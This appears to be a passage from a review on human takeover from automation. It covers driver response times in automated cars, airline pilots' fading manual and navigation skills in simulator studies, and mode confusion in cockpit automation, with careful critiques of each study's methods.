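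These experiments don't show how much of the problem came from going 30 minutes without driving, because they had no group driving by hand and no shorter automated drive. Drivers might have trusted the car just as much after five minutes. The results do show that drivers can respond poorly even in a real car on a real road surface. Together with the cone experiment, they suggest that a clear takeover request well before the hazard matters a great deal, although the cones were also easier to handle and the drivers had already practised on them.

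### Takeovers in ordinary traffic

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual: comparing simulator with on-road control transitions*, asked 12 people to drive a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. A display and a recorded voice prompted them to switch the partial automation on or off every 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers typically resumed control in 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 seconds for a separate group of 26 in a simulator. The slowest response on the road took 15.41 seconds, longer than the 10 seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 guarantees, but the drivers knew they should comply only when they felt it was safe, and nothing was forcing them to hurry.

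Eriksson and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the road and the simulator to the driving environment, including a greater sense of risk on the road. This is hard to establish because the controls and the drivers' training also differed. The Tesla drivers could use a stalk, the brake or the steering wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra driver training. If a touchscreen takes a second longer to operate, that delay would explain most of the gap, even if drivers responded to traffic in the same way.

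Eriksson and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times on the road and in the simulator, which they treat as strong support for simulator research. But they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before calculating it, which almost guarantees a high correlation. The result shows that both sets have many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but it can't show whether someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

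Two experiments in ordinary traffic tested non-critical takeovers from automation that let the driver do other things. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) had 20 people drive a Wizard of Oz car through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. Drivers took over faster as they gained experience, and automation had almost no effect on how they drove afterwards. In the other experiment, which Naujoks and co-workers ran on German motorways, all drivers took over safely and steadied the car within 5 seconds, according to Pipkorn and colleagues.

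These results are reassuring about the routine end of an automated drive, but they provide little evidence about rare emergencies, because researchers cannot ethically create them in public traffic. Rydström and colleagues also conclude that drivers need repeated practice before they can take over with ease, which most occasional users would not get.

Google's professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond when its prototypes failed on public roads, based on 272 events that Eriksson and colleagues cite from 2015. The drivers' job was to watch the car, so this average is closer to the best an alert supervisor can do than to what a customer would manage. People with this job don't always watch, as the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed.

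### The 2025 track tests

In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give 4.12 seconds as the minimum time a driver needs to take over safely before an obstacle. This figure is the sum of two averages, not a measured reaction time. The first average, 2.72 seconds, is from the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues and is based almost entirely on simulator data. The second, 1.40 seconds, is the average time left before impact when Li and colleagues' test drivers took over from cars that had failed to respond to an obstacle.

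The second number depends heavily on the instructions. When the car gave no warning and did nothing, the drivers were supposed to take over once they were 2 seconds or less from the obstacle. There were only two drivers, both young, experienced and fully briefed. A distracted or slower driver would need more time.

Li and colleagues also give a minimum of 1.87 seconds for taking over the steering when a car drifts out of its lane. They add the same 1.40 seconds to 0.47 seconds, which is how long before leaving the lane one of the cars gave its warning. The 0.47 seconds is therefore a measure of the warning's timing, not of how long a person takes to respond.

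Li and colleagues drove two Level 2 models towards obstacles and around bends on a closed track. Neither car issued a takeover request, though both sometimes gave other warnings. At 60 km/h, neither recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. When the cars started to leave the lane in fast bends, they warned the driver less than a second beforehand. When an obstacle warning led to a takeover, the drivers, who had been briefed, responded 0.48 to 1.83 seconds later. A driver who waits for a warning in such a car may therefore get it too late to use, or not at all.

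### What changes after several drives

L3Pilot, a European research project on Level 3 and Level 4 driving, studied how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to automation. Three of the studies in *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, followed people as they repeatedly used a motorway system. One took place in a simulator, one in a Wizard of Oz car and one in the project's road trials.

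In the simulator study, 60 ordinary drivers each completed six sessions with either a Level 3 or a Level 4 system. They could use the automation as they liked, and the system issued takeover requests when it reached its limits (Woerle, 2021). The researchers tracked eye movements, coded what people did during the drives, recorded brain activity in two drives to assess sleepiness, and used a standard method to rate takeovers from video.

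*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* reports that drivers using a simulated Level 3 system came to trust it more and feel safer and less stressed. They also spent more of the automated time on non-driving tasks, especially ones that needed both hands, and looked at the road less. Level 3 allows this behaviour, but it leaves drivers less prepared to respond, since holding a device was among the largest causes of delay in the simulator meta-analysis.

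Experience could also make takeovers easier, as it did in the Bay Area, where drivers became faster. Whether that outweighs the effect of more absorbing tasks probably depends on how often drivers are asked to take over. They get regular practice in six sessions that include takeovers at system limits, but might get almost none in six months of uneventful commuting. Metz and colleagues conclude that people get used to automation and rate it positively, but that researchers still need to find out whether and how it affects manual driving just after a takeover.

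The road studies were closer to real use but still had limits. Zerbe (2021), in *Long-Term User Acceptance and Trust in Automated Vehicles*, describes a test on public motorways at up to 130 km/h in which a hidden second driver controlled the car. The test left out roadworks, motorway entrances and exits, and bad visibility, which are some of the conditions in which a real system would probably need help. Merat, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain that most participants in the project's city trials sat in the front passenger seat, and some had to imagine being the driver. People in that seat can judge whether a ride feels safe but cannot take over.

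Similar changes appear with partial automation, where they are more worrying because the driver has to keep watching. In AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, drivers grew more relaxed about monitoring the automation over time and did more other tasks at the wheel. But the increase in other tasks was not clearly due to the automation. Drivers may have become more comfortable in an unfamiliar research car, which would also happen if they drove it manually.

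### The first Level 3 cars leave the market

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems, but S&P Global reported in April 2026 that BMW was discontinuing Personal Pilot in the updated 7 Series and that Mercedes was expected to drop Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS. The updated S-Class has since arrived in the United States without Drive Pilot, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*.

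The companies gave commercial reasons. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, quotes a Mercedes spokesman as saying the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit for customers when a more useful one was two or three years away. Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that being too early had taught the company to focus on what customers want. He now plans to skip to Level 4 some time after 2030. Level 4 would not need a driver on standby within its operating conditions.

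The systems were expensive and seldom usable. In Germany, they cost €6,000 to €7,000. For most of the time they were on sale there, they worked only on approved motorways, in good weather, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised its limit to 95 km/h. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. It cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied a key sensor.

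In these statements, no company blames drivers for failing to take over. But the statements don't show that drivers took over well, because the companies included no figures on how quickly customers responded or how often they failed to respond. L3Pilot released driving data, but L3Pilot (2022) warns that the data came from pre-production cars in an experimental setup and may not match the cars on sale. The shared data cover ordinary situations such as following another vehicle, driving in a traffic jam and changing lanes.

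### What customers' cars could show

Researchers would learn little about hard takeovers even from complete records of these cars. A system that works only in slow traffic and good weather mostly hands back control when the traffic speeds up or the approved stretch of road ends. At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car has about a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 130 km/h. The car is also designed to stop if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, so a failed takeover may never appear in crash statistics.

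Low sales also make it hard to estimate how often drivers fail at urgent takeovers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 cars each issued 50 takeover requests a year, and one request in a thousand was urgent. Only 500 of the 500,000 requests would be urgent. Even if drivers handled all 500 successfully, their true failure rate in urgent takeovers could still be as high as 0.6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With 1,000 cars, it could be almost 6 percent. A low failure rate across all takeovers could therefore hide a high one in the urgent situations that simulator researchers study.

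Such a record would also reveal little about long disuse. S&P Global mentions that the systems regularly switched off, which disappointed customers. Owners therefore probably had short automated drives, practiced taking over often, and drove the rest of the journey by hand. A better system that drove for hours in all weather would give its users much less practice, so good results from the first generation might not apply to it.

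Useful records would need to include successful takeovers. For each takeover request, researchers would need to know what triggered it, how long the automation had been on, what the driver was doing, how soon the driver responded, how the car moved over the next half-minute, and when the driver's previous takeover was.

Interviews can provide some of the information that cars don't record. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, people who used Tesla's partial automation said it switched itself off because it did not detect their hands on the wheel, even though they were supervising it. One said the car braked suddenly from 80 to about 40 mph in clear weather, and that they then stopped using the automation for about a month. These accounts show that everyday takeovers include false alarms and drivers losing patience, as well as the clear takeover requests used in experiments.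 But the accounts don't include response times, and drivers can't report problems they failed to notice.

Meanwhile, the companies are putting more effort into advanced partial automation, which is cheaper and works on many more roads. BMW's version allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, and Mercedes's new system also handles city streets. With both systems, the driver must still watch the road. These cars will produce far more data than the Level 3 models did, but the data will come from drivers who, like those Victor and colleagues tested, may have to act without any request from the car.

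## Flight simulators: which flying skills fade without practice

The effects of not using a skill for months or years are easier to study in airline pilots than in drivers, because airline pilots can go years without navigating by radio beacon or flying an approach on basic instruments. Researchers can put these pilots in a flight simulator, switch off the automation and see what they can still do.

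The best-known experiment of this kind is by Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen pilots from US airlines spent about five hours each in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at a NASA research centre. They had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 623 of them in the past year, and had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft. Casner and colleagues tested hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) separately from cognitive skills, which include knowing where the aircraft is, remembering the next step, and recognising and diagnosing a fault.

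### Flying the 747 by hand

To test hand-eye skills, the researchers asked the pilots to follow the flight management computer's route in three ways. In the first, the autopilot and autothrottle flew the plane. In the second, the pilot moved the controls by hand but had the autothrottle and a flight director, a display that works out the necessary movements and shows the pilot where to steer. In the third, the pilot flew on "raw data", reading the basic instruments and working out the control movements unaided.

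The pilots flew only the arrival on autopilot. On the approach, they followed two radio beams, a localizer for the runway centreline and a glide slope for the descent. They then flew a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or drifting so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

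| Errors | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: localizer | | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: glide slope | | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
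| Missed approach: course | | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Flying on raw data, pilots made errors on 34 of 336 assignments (10 percent), compared with 19 of 336 (6 percent) with the flight director. The only statistically significant difference was in speed during the missed approach. According to the paper's text, pilots did worse with the flight director on this measure, but the table shows the opposite, which makes more sense.

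Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were mostly intact. That conclusion is fair for the arrival and the approach, but less so for the missed approach, where a lot happens quickly. Each pilot had two speeds to hold in that phase, and at least six of the sixteen pilots must have failed to hold at least one of them.

The table also cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody tested them before their years with automation or compared them with pilots who flew by hand every day. Flying on raw data is harder for anyone. The researchers found no significant link between more practice and fewer errors, but only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off, so there was little chance of finding one.

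### Losing track of the aircraft

The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. They used VOR beacons, ground stations that a pilot tunes in one after another to follow a route. All 16 had trained thoroughly with these beacons at the start of their careers, but none still practised using them.

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without a mistake, although they could still work the equipment. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, 15 navigated to it, and none deviated from an assigned speed. But four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart but failed to descend to it, and the five altitude errors averaged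 4,686 feet.

The pilots therefore still knew the procedure for using a beacon, but they failed to keep going back to the chart to work out where they were and decide what to do next. The computer and its map display normally do this for them. In an interview for Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), Casner called building and updating this mental picture of the flight "flat-out intellectual work".

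The experimenters deliberately gave the pilots little help. Most of the pilots had never flown to the airport, Memphis, and the copilot worked for the experimenters and had instructions not to point out mistakes. A real copilot would have caught some of these mistakes. The sample is also small. If 7 of 16 pilots misjudge a point, the true share among similar pilots could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent.

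### Noticing a fault and following it anyway

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. The altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, the heading indicator pointed the wrong way, and finally a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. In the first two cases, other instruments still read correctly.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
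|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they had difficulty afterwards. All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the eleven who cross-checked it. At least nine pilots must have diagnosed the altimeter fault and still strayed, which means that many of them either diagnosed it too late or kept following the faulty instrument.

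The airspeed fault had the worst consequences. The stall warning on this aircraft is a stick shaker, which vibrates the controls when the wing is close to losing lift. Fourteen pilots responded to the first shake by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had between four and 13.

These results may partly reflect gaps in training rather than skill decay. Three of the 16 pilots did not remember having much early training with puzzling instrument readings. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised such faults in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures. Casner told Inside Science that pilots do not really learn how to plan an investigation of a fault. If so, some pilots who seem to have forgotten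 this skill never had it, as Bainbridge expected of operators who grow up with automation.

### Where the pilots' minds were

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked pilots whether they had just been thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated 20 percent of the time on autopilot, about 12 percent when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 percent on raw data. Flight Safety Foundation (2015), an industry safety body, describes a companion study from the same sessions, in which pilots' minds wandered during uneventful periods, although designers had meant the automation to give them time to plan ahead.

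Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more mistakes when navigating by beacon (r = 0.56, which would account for about 30 percent of the differences between them), but unrelated thoughts had no significant link with errors in flying by hand. During the airspeed fault, pilots whose minds had wandered more over the whole session had more stall warnings, and this correlation was stronger (r = 0.76). Both correlations are rough because there were only 16 pilots. Their 95 percent confidence intervals are about 0.1 to 0.8 for the navigation mistakes and 0.4 to 0.9 for the stall warnings.

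Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots differ in what they do with the time that automation frees up. Some follow the flight closely, comparing the computer's course with the chart and checking its calculations in their heads, which keeps their navigation skills in practice. Others program the route, let the computer fly it and think about something else. Over the years, these pilots would lose the habit of working out where they are.

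If this explanation is right, pilots could prevent the loss without flying more by hand. But the researchers measured the pilots' thoughts on one day, not over years of airline flying. A pilot who found the experiment dull might have paid less attention throughout and made more mistakes without having lost any skill. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record how closely pilots monitor the automation in ordinary service and then test them some years later.

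### Long-haul and short-haul crews

Several other researchers found that pilots who rarely fly by hand do it clearly worse. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers from one large European airline. The captains make few landings because each flight is long and they share the flying with colleagues, while the first officers land several times a week.

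Each pilot flew a 45-minute simulator scenario set at night, towards the end of a long flight. After a missed approach at Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to fly the second approach and land on raw data. The limit for keeping a licence is one "dot" on the scale that shows deviation from the localizer or glide slope.

| | 27 long-haul captains | 30 short-haul first officers |
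|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50.4 | 30.4 |
| Average career flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Average largest deviation above the glide slope | 0.80 dots | 0.48 dots |
| Average largest deviation to the right | 0.65 dots | 0.30 dots |
| Pilots outside the licensing limit | 7 | 2 |

Over the whole approach, the captains' error was about 2.5 times the first officers' sideways and 2.3 times vertically. The effect sizes were r = 0.73 and 0.74, so a pilot's group accounted for a little over half of the variation in accuracy. These effects are very large, but they would be smaller across all the airline's pilots, because Haslbeck and colleagues picked the two groups to be as different as possible. The number of pilots outside the limit is weaker evidence, because a split as uneven as 7 and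 2 would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the two groups were equally good.

Haslbeck and colleagues also describe earlier studies with similar findings. In a 1995 simulator study, Veillette found that pilots who were used to automation strayed further from the ideal flight path than other pilots. Ebbatson analysed a large set of flight data and found that accuracy depended more on how much pilots had flown in the previous few weeks than on their total career hours. For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. They had also overrated their own skills, so pilots may not know that they need practice.

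### Difficulty, recency or career experience

Much of the disagreement with Casner and colleagues is about what counts as an error. Their experiment counted pilots as off course only if the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues recorded every small deviation. A pilot can become half as accurate and still stay within the wider limits. Even among the long-haul captains, 20 of 27 stayed within one dot. Casner and colleagues describe some "rustiness" and read the 2010 paper by Ebbatson and his co-workers as showing the same thing, with few errors that would matter in operation. So precision seems to fade while basic control mostly survives. That would reconcile Bainbridge's worry about fine control with the research showing that people retain continuous tasks well.

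Lack of practice matters more when the task leaves less room for error, and pilots flying on raw data made by far the most speed errors during the busy missed approach. How the pilots were recruited may also have mattered. Casner's pilots volunteered, whereas nearly all of Haslbeck's had no choice because the airline selected them at random and put the experiment on their work schedule. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that volunteers tend to be the more skilled pilots.

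Career experience alone clearly does not keep a pilot's flying accurate, since the captains had more than four times as many hours as the first officers and flew less accurately. But the captains were also 20 years older, had left flight school much longer ago, and flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. The captains' recent simulator sessions had also concentrated more on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. Haslbeck and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to everyday flying because the airline's training covers the same material for everyone in the long run, but the last two simulator sessions could still have had an effect.

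*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separated some of these causes in a larger experiment with 126 randomly selected pilots, made up of captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. The pilots again flew an approach on raw data. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots less accurate than short-haul pilots. If age or time since flight school explained the errors, captains in both fleets should have done worst. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school, total hours or hours on the aircraft type.

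Lack of recent practice is therefore the best-supported explanation for worse flying by hand. Skilled pilots may choose to fly by hand more often because they enjoy it, which complicates studies that ask pilots how much they practise. Comparing fleets avoids this problem because schedules determine how often long-haul pilots land. Still, airlines did not assign these pilots to fleets at random, and the fleets also differ in aircraft, working hours and jet lag. *Flying the Needles* recommends letting crews fly on both fleets, or moving them between fleets more often. An airline could do this for a randomly chosen half of its long-haul pilots to measure how much of the lost skill they regain.

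The type of experience may matter more than the number of hours. Leonidov (2025) says in the review *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that pilots who did a lot of hand-flying in small aircraft often have stronger manual skills when they move to automated cockpits. All of Casner's pilots had this experience, and Casner and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for future pilots who get less of it.

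### Four months without flying

Unlike these studies, a classic experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), summarised by Casner and colleagues, followed the same people over a gap in practice. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, stopped them from flying at all for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, provided they had learned these skills thoroughly. But their cognitive skills, such as recalling the steps of a procedure and keeping track of which they had completed, had deteriorated significantly.

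The same difference appeared in the later 747 simulator experiment, but here years of automation cannot be the cause. Casner's pilots might have kept their hand-eye skills simply because they used them more, since eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none ever practised with the beacons. Mengelkoch and his co-workers had their participants stop flying altogether, and the hand-eye skills still lasted better.

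A skill that lasts four months may not last for years. A review by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 male undergraduates trained for either one hour or eight to keep a target centred in two dimensions. They returned after a day, a month, six months, a year or two years. Those with more training did better at first, but after two years the extra seven hours made no difference.

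Private pilots, who fly much less than airline crews, also seem to get worse. Seltzer and McBrayer (1971), in *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill*, tested 70 private and commercial pilots who had held their licences for between six months and nine years and found that their instrument flying appeared to decline with time. *Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* (2025) cites earlier research in which a manual skill, slow flight (controlling the aircraft close to its minimum speed), faded quickly in pilots who flew less than about 51 hours in eight months. That threshold is more than six hours a month, so pilots could lose the skill while still flying.

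### The decay curve and relearning

*Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks* (Wijlens, Zaal and Pool, 2020), a study by researchers at Delft University of Technology and NASA, provides the most detailed measurements of how control skill fades. The researchers used 38 novices, nearly all students, because working pilots cannot stop flying for half a year. The novices used a stick to try to keep a simulated airliner's wings and nose on a target that moved unpredictably. The aircraft was close to a stall, which made it slightly unstable. The novices trained for two and a half hours over four days, in 100 runs of 90 seconds.

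By the end of training, the novices' typical error had fallen from about 4.9 to 1.3 degrees in pitch (nose up or down) and from about 6.4 to 1.8 in roll (tilting sideways). One group of 13 then had no practice for six months. Another 13 came back for retests after three and six months, and the remaining 12 after two, four and six. At each group's first retest, the error had risen by an average of 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 in roll, so the novices had lost only about 5 percent of their gain in pitch and 13 percent in roll. They had learned roll more slowly and had less time to practise it once proficient, which probably explains the difference.

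Wijlens and colleagues found signs that skill fades quickly at first and then levels off. The groups did about equally badly at their first retest, whether it came after two, three or six months. The researchers had expected skill to hold up at first and then fade faster and faster, as it had in two comparable flying experiments.

The evidence for this curve is thin. Nobody was retested before about two months, so the early drop could have happened in the first week or the eighth. The groups of 12 or 13 people were also too small to show that two and six months have the same effect. The group that had practised once in between did worst at the six-month test, though not significantly, and the extra practice is unlikely to be the reason. Wijlens and colleagues call for at least twice as many people per group and gaps ranging from a few hours to several years.

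The lost skill came back quickly. To measure how quickly, the researchers fitted a learning curve to the errors:

error on run i = final level + (1 − F)^i × (starting level − final level)

F is the share of the remaining gap that a person closes with each run, so the number of runs needed to close half the gap is ln 2 / −ln(1 − F). For the two groups that had clearly got worse by the six-month test, their values of F give:

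| Runs needed to close half the gap | Original training | Retest at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch, no practice for six months | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| Pitch, one earlier retest at three months | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Roll, no practice for six months | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| Roll, one earlier retest at three months | 13.1 | 2.8 |

In three of the four cases, people relearned in about four minutes of practice what had originally taken them 12 to 20 minutes to learn. By the end of the 25-run session, neither group's error differed significantly from its level at the end of training, although one participant had still not recovered. Some of this improvement may be warming up rather than relearning. The distinction hardly matters for a pilot whose autopilot has just failed, because that pilot has to fly well without practicing first.

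The novices also moved the stick more after the gap. In the group with a six-month gap, the typical roll input rose from 2.1 degrees at the end of training to 3.2 at the start of the retest, then fell back to 2.0. Larger inputs together with larger errors fit Bainbridge's prediction of over-control. Wijlens and colleagues suggest that the participants may instead have been trying harder after a few months away, and the measurements so far are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

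Trained novices are an imperfect substitute for pilots. The students had only two and a half hours of practice, so pilots, who have far more, should retain basic control better. But the students had a single task, with nothing to remember, no radio calls and no decision about what to do next. Their results apply only to the hand-eye part of flying and are weak evidence of how a pilot would perform when steering and navigating at the same time.

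### Pilots who stop flying altogether

Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) studied how a break from flying affects airline pilots' cognitive skills in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the US aviation regulator. They tested 24 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or Boeing 737. Eight were current, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown one 12 to 24 months earlier. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles with the automation working, and the researchers analysed what they said and did.

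Pilots seemed most likely to forget how the automation works, such as what the flight management system does and how it interacts with the autopilot and autothrottle. Some also had trouble remembering where to find information on the displays. Pilots retained their knowledge of standard flight profiles and of the local terrain around Phoenix. The cognitive skills of collecting information, combining it and making estimates appeared more likely to fade than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away for more than a year used the first three skills slightly less often.

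Casner's pilots used the automation every week and had trouble without it, while these pilots had been away from the automation and had forgotten how parts of it work. The simplest explanation of both results is that people lose detailed knowledge they stop using, including knowledge of the automation itself.

Half of the 24 pilots had difficulty programming and checking a holding pattern, a loop flown while waiting, and current pilots did no better than those who had been away. Lubold and colleagues suggest that changes in technology and procedures, as well as time away, may expose weak knowledge, and that a skill performed the same way every time may become automatic and fail when circumstances change. With only four pilots per group on each aircraft type, individual differences could also hide a real effect of time away or create a false one.

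### Pilots who know they are being tested

Participants in all of these experiments knew that they were being assessed. Casner's pilots spent five hours in a simulator with experimenters behind them, and Wijlens's students knew that they would be coming back. People who expect a test pay attention and try hard, and may refresh their knowledge beforehand. Good results therefore show that pilots still have a skill when they are ready to use it, which is easier than using it in an unexpected failure after hours of quiet monitoring. The instrument faults in the 747 simulator came closest to a surprise, because nobody had told the pilots that the warning system was off. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, and 15 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning.

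## Mode confusion, silent failures and surprise

In most of the experiments described so far, a chime, a voice or an experimenter signalled when people should take over. Real failures don't always come with a signal. A driver with the skills to avoid a stopped lorry may still hit it because they assumed the car would brake.

Mode confusion is a false belief about what the automation is doing or which tasks it has taken on. A silent failure, in which the automation can no longer handle the situation but issues no takeover request, can cause mode confusion instantly because the person still believes the automation is handling it. An automation surprise occurs if the person then notices the vehicle doing something unexpected.

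### How a crew loses track of a mode

A mode is a setting that determines the automation's goal and the controls it uses to reach that goal. An airliner's automation can change mode by itself as well as when a pilot selects a new one. It may do so when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or a safety limit, for instance. On a Boeing 737-300, a pilot can set the autopilot to climb at a fixed rate. If the rate is too high, the autopilot switches to another climb mode that keeps the airspeed safe.

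A more dangerous change can happen on some larger Boeing aircraft when the crew is too high on the approach:

1. The crew selects a mode called flight level change to descend quickly. The autothrottle reduces thrust to idle, and the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose.
2. When the thrust levers reach idle, the autothrottle changes to a mode called HOLD and stops moving them. Nobody has commanded this change, and the main sign of it is one short word at the top of the flight display.
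3. Near the correct descent path, the pilot switches off the autopilot and raises the nose by hand to stay on the path. The autopilot is no longer using the nose to control speed, and the autothrottle is not using thrust to control it either.
4. The crew expects the autothrottle to add thrust if the aircraft gets too slow, because it does so in most other modes. In HOLD it does not.

The aircraft then slows at a rate of about

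g × (drag/weight − sin γ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and γ the angle of descent. If drag is a tenth of the weight, the path slopes down at 3 degrees and idle thrust is negligible, that is 0.47 m/s², or 0.9 knots a second. A crew that looks away from the airspeed for 20 seconds will find it 18 knots lower. Asiana flight 214, which crashed in San Francisco in 2013, lost speed in a similar way.

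*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) lists three conditions that typically contribute to such events, all present here: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew does not fully understand it, and the feedback is weak.

### What pilots know about the automation

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots understood the modes of the 737-300. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator that did not move. Fourteen averaged 1,011 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training for the aircraft. An instructor acted as both the other pilot and air traffic control. During quiet periods, the researchers asked what the automation would do next or how the pilot would handle a given event.

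Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots as a group did much worse on events that are rare in airline service.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| How would you abort the take-off at 40 knots? | 4 of 20 disconnected the autothrottle without prompting |
| Which autothrottle modes will the display show during take-off? | 5 of 20 named both of the main ones |
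| At what altitude does the go-around mode become available? | 5 of 20 |
| How can you leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following both radio beams? | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| What happens if the glide slope signal fails above 1,500 feet? | 54% |
| What happens if it fails below 1,500 feet? | 15% |

At 40 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the levers towards take-off thrust, so if the pilot only pulls them back, it pushes them forward again. From 64 knots it no longer moves them, so the usual procedure works only from that speed upwards. Three of the 16 pilots who left the autothrottle out of their answers realised their mistake as soon as the researchers asked whether they would disconnect it. They had the knowledge but did not think to use it, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

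The researchers also made the glide slope signal fail at about 3,000 feet. The glide slope indicator and the flight director's steering bars vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. This suggests that pilots can easily miss a failure when the only warning is that something disappears. The researchers didn't time the delays precisely. An aircraft descending at a typical 700 feet a minute would reach the ground from that height in a little over four minutes, so even a two-minute delay would use up about half of the remaining approach.

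Experience helped prevent some errors. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks in the scenario. Five experienced pilots selected the approach mode without first lowering the target altitude, then were surprised that the aircraft stayed level. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Routine airline flying gives pilots practice in a few reliable methods and little reason to discover what those methods don't cover.

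These gaps differ from skill decay. Nobody had tested the pilots when they first qualified, so some may have forgotten what they once knew. But the trainees had just finished learning and did no better overall. Bainbridge's worry that operators would never learn some of what they need to know for a takeover fits the results at least as well as forgetting does.

It is also easier to make a mistake when describing an aborted take-off than when performing one. A pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them move forward again, and two participants said they would hold them back just in case. But Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who does not expect the movement would be ready to resist it.

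Automation newer than the 737-300's did not remove the problem. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran a full simulated flight on the Airbus A320, then one of the most advanced airliners, and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred. Crews seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's systems act more independently and are more closely connected to each other.

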